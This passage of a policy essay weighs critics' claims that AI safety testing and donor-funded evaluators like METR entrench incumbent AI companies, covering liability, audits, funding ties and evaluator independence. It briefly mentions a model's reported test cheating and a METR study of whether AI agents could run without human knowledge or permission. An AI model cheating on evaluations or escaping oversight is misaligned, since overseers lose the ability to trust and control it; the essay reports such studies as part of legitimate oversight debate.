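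Sacks's accusation contains two claims, one about honesty and one about competition. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That is one journalist's impression, but the Sacks posts that Pietsch reported contain no evidence of pretence. The claim about competition doesn't depend on whether Clark and Amodei are sincere, since the bootleggers in Yandle's story profited from bans on Sunday liquor sales even though the Baptists sincerely supported those bans.

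Amodei and Sacks argued about this again in August 2026. Amodei wrote that the rules Anthropic supports slow the leading developers but not their smaller rivals, because they exempt companies below set levels of revenue or training spending, according to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026). Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses drivers in many American states and is known for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, objected that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. But an industry can thrive while its rules keep newcomers out. American airlines grew enormously during the decades when the Civil Aeronautics Board admitted no new major carrier.

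### The dispute over METR

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together and to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. He named METR as a suitable evaluator, and within a day Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, told the companies to stop pretending they needed to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also denied that METR was independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

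These quotations come from a Townhall column by Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator. Erickson noted that Amodei's essay asked Congress to require transparency and third-party audits but did not mention product liability. He argued that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily afford and a start-up cannot. He said liability would cost Anthropic more because it grows with what a product does.

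Suppose the law in the earlier example made developers pay for the harm their products cause, instead of requiring $10 million of tests, and this harm averaged 0.1% of revenue. The large company would pay $65 million a year and the small one $50,000. A large company that cared only about profit would choose the tests, and the small one would choose liability.

Actual lawsuits can differ from this average. A single large judgment could bankrupt a small developer, while a company with $65 billion in revenue could pay it and keep operating. Companies also have to pay lawyers even when they win, so liability has a fixed cost too. Erickson's contrast is sound for frequent, modest harms but weaker for rare disasters, which dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to prevent.

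Erickson also argued that Amodei wanted the government to mediate because competitors who agree among themselves how fast to move risk breaking antitrust law. Economic theory gives this some support. Salop and colleagues showed that a rule which raises costs across an industry can substitute for an agreement to restrict output, and can raise the profits of both large and small producers at their customers' expense. But a limit on speed preserves the leaders' advantage only if it also binds their rivals, who could otherwise catch up. Erickson put Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones, and a limit that did not bind Meta would help it close that gap.

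He considered Meta the company most exposed to new rules because of these models. But by his own figures, Meta made more than $60 billion in profit the previous year, so it could easily afford the tests. A rule requiring safeguards that only closed models can have could hurt Meta's open models, but the fixed cost of an audit would not. He also warned that if Congress tied federal approval to model size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and start-ups would not. But a developer below such a threshold normally doesn't need approval at all.

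At the end of the column, Erickson disclosed that he had asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to "pull the threads together", and that Claude wrote everything above the disclosure with only a few edits from him. He presented Claude's verdict of a "well-orchestrated campaign for regulatory capture" as part of the story. The verdict isn't independent evidence, because a model asked to connect a set of facts will usually connect them. The column also repeats the false claim that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first funding round. Wilcox (2026) avoided that mistake when he made a similar case in The Blaze after Anthropic went public.

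### Evaluators as gatekeepers

Some critics also argue that testing rules would protect large companies even if testing were free. If a law required a licensed evaluator to approve each frontier model before release, a new company would need approval from people with ties to its established competitors. Few organisations know how to do this work, and many of their staff come from the leading developers or from groups that the same donors support. Erickson predicted that METR would be the evaluator "with the badge" and that nonprofits with the same donors would supply the government's experts.

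This system could favour incumbents even if nobody in it were corrupt. An evaluator must decide which risks matter, how much evidence is enough and whether a safeguard is adequate. Evaluators who have spent years working with closed models may regard an open release as reckless, perhaps with good reason. If only two or three organisations can do the tests and each test takes weeks, some companies will have to wait, and an evaluator that already works inside the large companies will understand their systems sooner than a newcomer's.

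Hot Air, a conservative news site, published a broader version of this argument in December 2026, after Amodei proposed that American law require testing by government agencies or government-licensed private organisations. The article alleges that Anthropic and its associates directly control the whole network of likely evaluators, and that Anthropic funded them. The public record contradicts this for METR, which takes no money from AI companies and has little recorded funding from Moskovitz's or Tallinn's giving. Infobae's account of the September dispute described METR's links to former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but found no evidence that METR follows Anthropic's instructions or that the two have a coordinated plan to capture regulation.

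The more modest version of the argument still stands after these corrections. It requires that evaluators be scarce, share an outlook and have the legal power to stop a release, a power METR lacks today. It does not require Anthropic to control METR. A government could weaken the argument by licensing evaluators from outside the network, paying them from public funds, setting deadlines for decisions and letting companies appeal. Amodei's proposal would allow the government to supply the evaluators itself, but whether the government could hire enough of them is uncertain, given what AI companies pay.

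### The critics' own interests

Many of the people who make these arguments would gain from lighter regulation. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, which would be worth less if compliance were expensive, though it has also invested in two incumbents, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Andreessen has been on Meta's board since 2008, and the rules his firm prefers would protect Meta's open-weight models. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, another venture capital firm that has invested in AI companies. Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, though in 2024 he also joined the board of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. LeCun worked for Meta when he accused its competitors, and has since founded his own AI company.

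If receiving a grant makes a safety researcher a probable bootlegger, as Andreessen suggested, then owning stakes in AI start-ups makes an investor one too. But Andreessen wrote in the same essay that impugning people's motives was not enough and that their arguments deserved an answer on the merits. The barrier-to-entry argument should also be judged on its merits, whoever profits from it.

### Who must test, and what else they spend

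The argument holds only if the rules apply to small firms. The $10 million example assumed no exemptions, but Clark and Amodei both say the laws they support include them. Such exemptions fit Stigler's view that small firms have more influence in politics than in markets. When the American government rationed the right to import cheap foreign oil in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. An exemption can still be too narrow, however. The Hot Air article includes an allegation that model legislation from Anthropic sets its threshold at about a hundredth of the computing power that today's leading AI models require, which could subject many companies far from the frontier to the rules.

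For the rules to protect large companies, testing must also be expensive compared with training, because revenue can be a poor guide to what an AI company can afford. A start-up with $50 million in revenue may have $2 billion from investors to train a model that competes with the best. Tests costing $10 million would add 0.5% to that budget and would hardly affect its decision to enter the market. Another company with the same revenue might spend $5 million adapting an existing model for hospitals or law firms, and the same tests would triple its development costs. If a law covered only the first company, testing fees would do little to keep it out of the market, though it could still lose customers it needs while waiting several months for an evaluator's approval.

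## The case that testing takes the place of stronger remedies

Even a test that cost small firms nothing could help the largest developers if governments adopted it instead of a rule that would cost those developers more. Two groups of critics who agree on little else make this argument. One is concerned with the harm AI systems already do and the power of the companies that sell them, and many of its members see talk of extinction as a distraction. The other fears extinction above all and wants governments to restrict or ban the development of the most powerful systems. Both believe testing lets the companies carry on much as before.

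### Present harms and market power

In September 2026, as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their own models could endanger humanity, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that existential risk was again pushing aside dangers that exist today. She told the Associated Press that armies' AI systems are "already used to kill people", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. A dangerous-capability evaluation would miss many of the problems she had in mind, because a model that can't help someone build a bomb can still help an army choose the wrong target.

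The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and West, 2025) that asking whether an individual AI system is good or bad distracts from the few companies that control the computing power, the data and the routes to customers. In 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI looked like challengers to the technology giants. Two years later, the leading companies were Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the last two depended on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for backing. Testing OpenAI's next model would not reduce that dependence. It would also do little for people whom banks, employers or courts judge with software they cannot see or challenge.

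In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of human-level AI to a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics, which they call the "TESCREAL bundle". The bundle includes effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. Many AI safety donors have ties to it. Gebru and Torres argued that developers use the language of safety to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power. The history of an idea can't settle whether the danger is real, but the paper also contains an engineering argument that doesn't depend on that history. They argued that engineers test a product against a defined purpose. If a company wants its model to do everything, nobody can list the conditions under which it must work safely, so no set of tests will be enough. They would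 rather have researchers build systems for specific tasks.

AI Now has criticized audits as well as capability tests. In 2023 it published a critique of algorithmic audits, warning that they could entrench the industry's power and draw attention away from structural measures. It also objected that audits can leave much of the work of proving harm to the people with the fewest resources. An auditor can find that a hiring tool treats men and women equally without asking whether employers should use such tools at all. AI Now's complaint about audits is therefore close to its complaint about capability tests, since both examine a product without addressing the company's power.

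### How safe is safe enough

Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, argues that the people who build AI have taken over the public's decision about how much risk to accept. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) contrast AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that experts estimate how likely an accident was and how much harm it would do, and that society then decide, through its elected institutions, how much of that risk to accept. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power equal to the risks people accept in everyday life, about 100 deaths a year per million people.

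Engineers then have to show that a particular system stays within such a limit. On one standard scale, a safety function at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold instead describes a kind of capability without setting an acceptable probability of disaster, and OpenAI can rewrite it.

Khlaaf and West accuse AI developers and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean using the vocabulary of safety engineering for weaker methods. A safety case, for example, is traditionally a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. The safety target is set separately, but they argue that Google DeepMind's frontier safety framework uses the safety case to produce it. They also point out that aviation authorities certify a particular design against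 particular requirements, and have no test for vehicles in general. Most dangerous-capability evaluations, by contrast, examine a general-purpose model outside any particular use.

Khlaaf and West explain well who sets the thresholds, but they are less helpful on how to replace them. Engineers can often estimate how frequently a pump or valve fails, but nobody has comparable data on how often a chatbot will enable a poisoning that would otherwise have failed. A legislature could therefore set a limit that no developer could prove it had met. Khlaaf and West might reply that a developer who cannot prove it should not deploy the model. Their paper is mainly about military and other safety-critical systems, where the intended use is easier to specify. They also accept that capability evaluations can be useful when they draw on systematic safety methods.

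Later events have supported their worry about thresholds that companies can change. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models improved. Anthropic ranked first, with a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). So people in the donors' own circle also criticize voluntary frameworks.

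In Nature that September, Khlaaf called for independent oversight with meaningful penalties, as in aviation and banking, according to a summary by the AI Now Institute. Conrad Stosz, who used to run the American government's AI testing centre and now works for an evaluator, told the Associated Press that the companies were vowing to set the terms of their own audits and pick the evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from his old agency. Amodei's later proposal for government or government-licensed testers would meet part of this objection.

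### The fellows in Congress

Testing could begin to displace stronger remedies through the people who advise legislators. In October 2023 Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

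The three senators leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI developers, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. American law allows nonprofits to pay for such fellows, and other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also do so.

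Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement "a conflict of interest". He said fellows should not draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its senior programme officers, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Stretton described the fellows as staff the AI industry was inserting into Congress, but the money came from a philanthropic funder with ties to AI companies, and Politico described no payments from the companies themselves.

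Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said this could happen even if every fellow gave honest advice, because Congress pays attention to technology only briefly and people in Washington feel that "we get one shot".

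Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He said many of the policy groups it funded did not share its worries about catastrophe, and he called the idea that money motivated its work "misguided". He added that the OpenAI grant was not an investment, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that rules aimed at frontier models would burden the richest companies and help smaller ones. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices. He did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

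Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy offered to consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also wrote that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Spokespeople for Blumenthal and for Martin Heinrich, one of Schumer's three colleagues, said the senators made their own decisions.

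The reporting shows who paid the fellows and where they worked, but it doesn't identify any bill that they weakened or any remedy that they kept off the agenda. Blumenthal's own plan, published with Senator Josh Hawley, combined licences with a right for people to sue over harm from AI, so in that case concern about catastrophe did not displace liability.

### Tests with nothing to trigger

The critics who want binding limits share Open Philanthropy's fear of catastrophe. An adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has argued that evaluations do more harm than good.

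Apollo Research's account of how its work reduces risk assumes that laws will require outside audits and action when an audit finds something worrying. The adviser objected that no such laws existed and knew of no model that an outside evaluation had ever blocked or delayed. Meanwhile, people who might have campaigned for those laws were designing tests.

Leading researchers have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so the adviser thinks developers should bear the burden of proving that their work won't do so. Evaluators instead let development continue unless someone shows that a model is dangerous. A good result can't show that a model is safe either, since Britain's AI Security Institute says its evaluations do not aim to designate any system as "safe".

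Finally, the adviser argued that evaluators depend on the companies they test. Developers decide who gets access, when and on what terms. Staff move between developers and evaluators, and METR's founder had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The adviser also cited unnamed insiders who said they would lose access if they criticized companies publicly. That allegation doesn't fit METR's recent history well. OpenAI brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack only weeks after METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. But a company may tolerate an unflattering technical finding more readily than a call to shut down its research.

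Defenders of evaluations answer that laws now exist and that evaluators helped to pass them, citing the EU's AI Act, California's transparency law and New York's RAISE Act, among others. Illinois has gone further on audits. SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This answers half of the first objection, because a duty to commission an audit is different from a duty to withhold a model that fails a test.

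The defenders also say that legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run. A government could create an agency with broad powers and let it work out the details, but that takes more political will. In the United States, companies did not have to prove that a new drug worked until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, and by then the Food and Drug Administration had decades of experience. This history supports the case for preparing early, though it also suggests that preparation may achieve little until there is a disaster.

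Tests could make strict laws less likely. When METR concludes that a model is below the Critical threshold, a legislator may decide there is no hurry. A law based on companies' own frameworks also starts from the measures those companies were willing to propose. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads an AI safety advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the industry's recent talk of caution was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for something stronger.

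### Selection without a plan

Some effective altruists worry that donors could capture AI safety groups without intending to. Anthropic's founders and employees are about to have billions of dollars to give away. Most of them presumably believe that the company does more good than harm, so they will tend to support groups whose work is compatible with its survival, and those groups will grow while groups that want to shut the company down will not.

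Differences in funding growth would soon matter. Suppose an evaluator and a campaign for a halt to AI development start with equal budgets, and the evaluator's grows by 30% a year while the campaign's grows by 5%. After five years, the evaluator has almost three times as much money. Neither has changed its views, and no donor has told either what to say, but a legislator looking for advice is now much more likely to meet the evaluator's staff.

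Investor-funded AI safety testing is usually compared to doctors' training paid for by drug companies. The courses can favour the sponsors' products even if every lecturer is honest, because sponsors choose which courses to support. In AI, a similar selection may happen earlier, in who becomes a funder, because people who think Anthropic should not exist are unlikely to work there and receive its shares.

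People who make this argument predict that within about five years, wealth from Anthropic will supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits will grow more slowly than the rest. They would count it against their theory if most of the money came from outside the industry and the groups it supported produced findings that led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

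But slow growth among the stricter groups would not prove capture, because donors who owned no AI shares might also reject them if they considered a halt unwise or unachievable. A better test would compare donors with similar beliefs about AI risk, some of whom own AI shares and some of whom don't. If both made the same grants, share ownership would explain little about their choices.

### Liability and the firm that cannot pay

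Tests that take the place of other remedies benefit the largest companies only if those remedies would hurt them more than the tests do. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, thinks existing liability law could. In *Slippery slop*, she noted that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law all apply to AI companies, and that courts can hold executives personally responsible. She compared the companies' promises of self-regulation to Meta's, which she said seemed designed to head off government scrutiny. Jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

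Those trials point to an advantage of lawsuits over voluntary tests. A developer can decide what an evaluator sees, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's study of Anthropic's research. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a developer to hand over internal documents. A jury can also find that the developer was careless even if it fully followed its own framework. Because a product with more users can injure more people, the largest companies face the most claims.

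Courts can sometimes stop a practice altogether. In nineteenth-century California, miners used jets of water to blast away hillsides to expose gold. In 1884, a court order in effect outlawed the method without a new statute (Los Angeles Times, *Of course the government should regulate AI*, 2026). By then, the mining had devastated parts of the Sacramento Valley.

Liability works less well when the harm is larger than the company. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof" problem in 1986. Let *h* be the cost of an accident, *y* the assets of the company that might cause it, and *p(x)* the probability of the accident if the company spends *x* on precautions. Society would want the company to minimise

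x + p(x) × h

But a company can't lose more than it owns. If *y* is smaller than *h*, a company that cares only about its own money will minimise

x + p(x) × y

A company that does not have to pay for all the harm it causes will spend too little on safety. It may also enter a dangerous business that it would otherwise have avoided.

Suppose an accident that would cost $10 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year, and precautions costing $20 million would halve that chance. The precautions would reduce the expected harm by $50 million, so they are worth buying. A company that could pay the full $10 billion in damages would buy them, because its expected damages would fall by the same $50 million. A start-up with $100 million in assets would save only $500,000 in expected damages, so it would do better to take the risk.

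Liability for rare disasters therefore affects large companies' decisions much more than small ones'. That should appeal to people who think testing laws favour incumbents, but it leaves start-ups with little reason to be careful. Even the largest companies could not pay for the worst outcomes, and no court could award damages after human extinction. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, more than ten times what Anthropic was worth when it went public.

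The remedies that economists discuss for this problem include requiring developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum level of assets. Either requirement would create the kind of barrier to entry that critics dislike in testing laws. The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a much larger one, so that companies pay for the disaster in advance. This works only if smaller accidents come first and a victim can prove what caused the harm. If a terrorist used a model's advice, a court might hold only the terrorist liable.

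Shavell had also compared liability with safety regulation in 1984. He argued that regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit, and that liability works better when the company knows more about the risks than the regulator does. Both sets of conditions seem to apply to frontier AI, which is a reason to use regulation and liability together.

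### Audits of products in use

Present-harms audits catch problems that a pre-deployment test cannot, because they examine what a product does to real people. Regulators can also aim them at incumbents. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms, but not small ones, pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide revenue for breaking the act's rules.

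Most AI models reach people through other companies' products, however, and an audit law may put the cost on those companies. New York City's rule on hiring software, for example, applies to the employer, which could be a local firm using a tool built on an OpenAI model. The rule places no duties on OpenAI. Employers also decide whether the rule covers their software. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a study published in 2024, they found published audit results from only 18. Auditing hiring rates for bias also would not reveal whether the same model can help someone attack a power grid.

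### Changing who owns what

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for structural remedies in AI. They divide the industry into layers, from chips and cloud computing up to models and applications, and argue that a few companies dominate the lower layers. A company that sells cloud computing and also makes its own models can favour those models over its customers'. Narechania and Sitaraman would let governments keep such businesses under separate ownership, require equal treatment of customers, or offer publicly owned computing power as an alternative.

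Separation would affect the largest companies directly. Google makes its own models, sells computing power to rival developers and owns a stake in Anthropic. A strict rule could force it to choose between these businesses, which no capability test would do, however badly a Google model performed. Khan wants Congress to consider breaking up the AI giants for this reason, but she puts mandatory testing of advanced models on the same list, so at least one prominent advocate of break-ups doesn't see the two as competing remedies.

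Break-ups take a long time, and courts often hesitate to order them. The Google search case took five years, and Google kept Chrome. A break-up could also make AI more dangerous if it left more companies racing each other, each with fewer assets to lose in a lawsuit. And a remedy against one incumbent may strengthen another. Brennan and colleagues observed that OpenAI offered to buy Chrome if the court forced Google to sell it.

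## The funders' and evaluators' case

Funders and evaluators have five replies to these critics, about the donors' motives, what the donors stand to gain, the evaluators' own rules, the uses of test results, and the shortage of other money. Each reply needs its own support, because a reader who believes Tallinn is sincere may still doubt that METR's rules protect it from pressure.

### Concern before investment

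Tallinn began to worry about AI twelve years before he invested in Anthropic. In March 2009 he spent four hours at a San Francisco airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned early that AI could destroy humanity, and came away persuaded, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He later became an early backer and board member of DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor in April 2023.

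The strategy depends on AI companies finding investors whether or not Tallinn invests. If he takes a share of a funding round, it can't go to someone who cares only about returns, and the company grows no faster than it would have without him. He may also gain some influence. When he led Anthropic's first round, he took no board seat and argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his worries. He liked the idea of a company focused on safety, but even then he had doubts, because creating another developer was also "proliferation" and might speed up the race.

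By 2023 Tallinn had decided that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking developers to pause for six months, and neither Anthropic nor the other AI developers he had funded signed it. Jack Clark said Anthropic did not sign petitions as a matter of policy. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most careful developer he had seen, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be building such systems. He wanted governments to cap the computing power companies could use to train new models. This would have restricted the core business of a company he partly owned, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he uses safety to protect his investment.

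Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy also began funding AI safety before Anthropic existed, in 2015, according to Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. In 2016, Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance that within twenty years AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. So neither donor can have taken up the cause to defend shares in Anthropic.

However, the order of events doesn't rule out that the shares had an effect later. A critic argued to Tallinn in a 2025 online forum exchange that investing in a company signals approval of it and makes it socially harder to criticize afterwards. Tallinn agreed about the signal and wrote that it had made him hesitate and was a big reason why someone else he knew of had declined to invest. He also accepted that nobody could be sure whether the safety work he had paid for made up for the extra competition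 his investments had encouraged.

He thought Anthropic's founders would have raised as much without him, perhaps on better terms, although the names of safety-minded investors may have helped them recruit. It was not obvious to him that the world would have been better if he had refused.

If Tallinn is right, he did little to speed Anthropic up, but he also had little leverage over it, because a company that can easily replace an investor doesn't have to listen to him. By the time of the Semafor interview, Google had invested $300 million, more than twice the total of the round he led.

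Tallinn summed up his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". It works as a hedge, because his wealth grows fastest if AI advances quickly, which is also when he thinks safety work will most need money. But his giving then depends on the success of the companies that worry him. His published grant priorities went well beyond testing and included liability laws, limits on the speed of AI development and a global off-switch. The critic thought most of them too complicated to put real pressure on the companies. Tallinn replied that the list was out of date and passed the criticism to the people revising it.

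### Shares in a foundation

Moskovitz says that a foundation holds all of his Anthropic shares, so he gains nothing personally if they rise. If it is an ordinary American private foundation, tax law forbids it to return assets to its donors or do most kinds of business with them. He could not spend the gains on a house or leave them to his heirs.

That removes the private profit on which the comparison with bootleggers depends, but a higher share price would still let him give away more. A private foundation must distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year, so one that held $4 billion of Anthropic shares would have to give away $200 million a year on their account. If a new liability law cut Anthropic's value by a quarter, that figure would fall to $150 million. The more sincerely a donor believes that his grants save lives, the more reason he has to care about the lost $50 million,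 so he can have a conflict of interest without being selfish.

The conflict of interest is more likely to affect close decisions, such as a choice between two promising nonprofits when only one campaigns for rules that would hurt Anthropic. A donor who thought a law would noticeably reduce the risk of human extinction would be unlikely to oppose it to protect $50 million a year in grants. The foundation could remove the conflict by selling the shares, once it is free to do so, and putting the money into something unconnected with AI.

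Tallinn can't make the same argument, because an investment firm holds his shares. Coefficient Giving can say that it never received Moskovitz's shares, and Berger told Smith that his organisation lacks "the same personal stakes" as others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. But it depends heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna for its grant money, so a fall in their foundation's wealth could reduce its grants.

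When Coefficient, under its old name, announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Holden Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. Disclosing a conflict lets outsiders discount the decision, but the person with the conflict still takes part unless they recuse themselves. Berger and Oehlsen mention Anthropic several times in the main text of their essay, but they do not discuss Moskovitz's shares or explain who steps aside when a grant could affect the company. Coefficient could answer much of the criticism by publishing a recusal rule.

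### The evaluators' rules

A donor's financial interest, however strong, can affect a test only if the donor influences the evaluator. Evaluators say their rules prevent such influence.

METR calls accurate and impartial assessments of companies its "highest priority". Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in the relevant assessment. It refuses money from AI companies and from employees of frontier developers, and it refuses payment for assessing risks, according to its *Featured Research* page, which covers both its reviews of developers' safety claims and its tests of models.

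METR does accept access to models and free tokens (the units of text by which developers measure and charge for use) from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It needs some of this to test the models at all, but it also uses free tokens for general research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to pay for. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff now also have Anthropic hardware and office space. METR could keep the access it needs for testing and pay the normal price for the rest.

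Apollo Research charges the companies it tests but refuses fees that depend on the outcome. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation, and it turns down work that would misrepresent its research. The recusal rule covers a tester who owns shares in the company, but not one who hopes to work there next year or has friends there.

Neither organisation's published rules address donors who own part of the company under review, or people who move between funders and evaluators. Ajeya Cotra, who used to oversee grants for technical AI safety research at Open Philanthropy, is now on METR's technical staff. Her move is a documented tie, but not evidence that anyone has altered a finding.

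Funders say they don't want to dictate findings. Berger and Oehlsen cite two studies of whether chatbots make biological attacks easier, both by groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens. The other, from RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially raise the risk of an attack. Open Philanthropy also ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI risk, and gave the top prize to a Forecasting Research Institute paper that strongly challenged those views.

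These examples are good evidence against the claim that Coefficient pays for alarming results. They are weaker evidence that it would fund work that threatened Anthropic, since a researcher can doubt that chatbots help terrorists without wanting to close any AI company. Evaluators can at least point to some unwelcome findings. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) judged that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion.

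The critics have a stronger point about access. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says that depending on a company's money limits how far an evaluator can criticise, and credits METR with solving that problem. But METR still depends on companies for access, the essay says, which limits what it can do. METR's own account suggests that needing access can limit criticism too.

In early 2026 METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The four companies showed METR their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the public report. METR considered this a clear improvement on earlier arrangements, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also lists the concessions it made. Any company could have withdrawn without the public learning of it until it approved the use of its private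 information. Companies could also remove private details, and METR pointed out a removal only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced the design of the study and some smaller decisions. It had been slow to contest redactions and had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR still stood by its conclusions. A reader commented below the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

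That may be less true now. Amodei and Altman promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, so a public break with METR would embarrass either company. Under the October arrangement, METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic without prior approval. CNA reports that Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design.

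Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, even an evaluator working inside a developer could miss what its employees know.

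### Evidence for courts, auditors and governments

Defenders of testing see it as a source of facts that lawsuits, audits and binding limits can all use, though critics who favor those approaches often treat it as a competitor. Berger and Oehlsen place evaluations under "visibility", the first of three aims that guide Coefficient's AI safety grants, and argue that companies, governments and civil society all make better decisions when they know what a model can do. Developers can't fully predict a model's abilities before they build it. Without tests, a dangerous ability might be discovered only after millions of people had begun using the model.

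Some laws cannot work without safety tests. If a legislature banned the release of models that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, nobody could obey or enforce the ban without a test for that ability. In March 2025 METR asked the American government to prepare for such rules. It proposed mandatory reports on large training runs, external oversight of developers' safety plans above some level of scale, and tighter security once a model's capabilities passed a threshold. Only the last of these would need a capability test to determine when it applies, because the other two depend on scale, which can be measured by computing power. METR left the timing open, recommending that the government bring in these measures "as future circumstances may warrant".

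Test results could also help in court. If someone used a chatbot to make a poison and the victims sued its developer for negligence, they would generally have to show that the developer should have foreseen the danger, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure led to the harm. The developer could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable if a report written before the release had warned that the model gave novices accurate instructions. An experiment comparing people who used the model with people who had only a search engine would help the court decide whether the poisoner could have managed without it. Auditors also need test results to check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, because the safeguards it requires depend on which threshold the model has crossed.

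The argument applies to fewer cases than its supporters sometimes suggest. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies without a dangerous-capability evaluation, New York City's auditors need only hiring data, and the Google search case depended on contracts and market share. Capability tests matter most for preventing rare disasters, where waiting for evidence from real victims would be unacceptable.

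A test can also help the defendant. A developer whose model passed would show the report to the jury as proof of reasonable care, even if the evaluators had tested for the wrong danger. Victims might not know about a damaging result if the developer had the right to keep it private. A judge could order its disclosure, but only once someone had sued.

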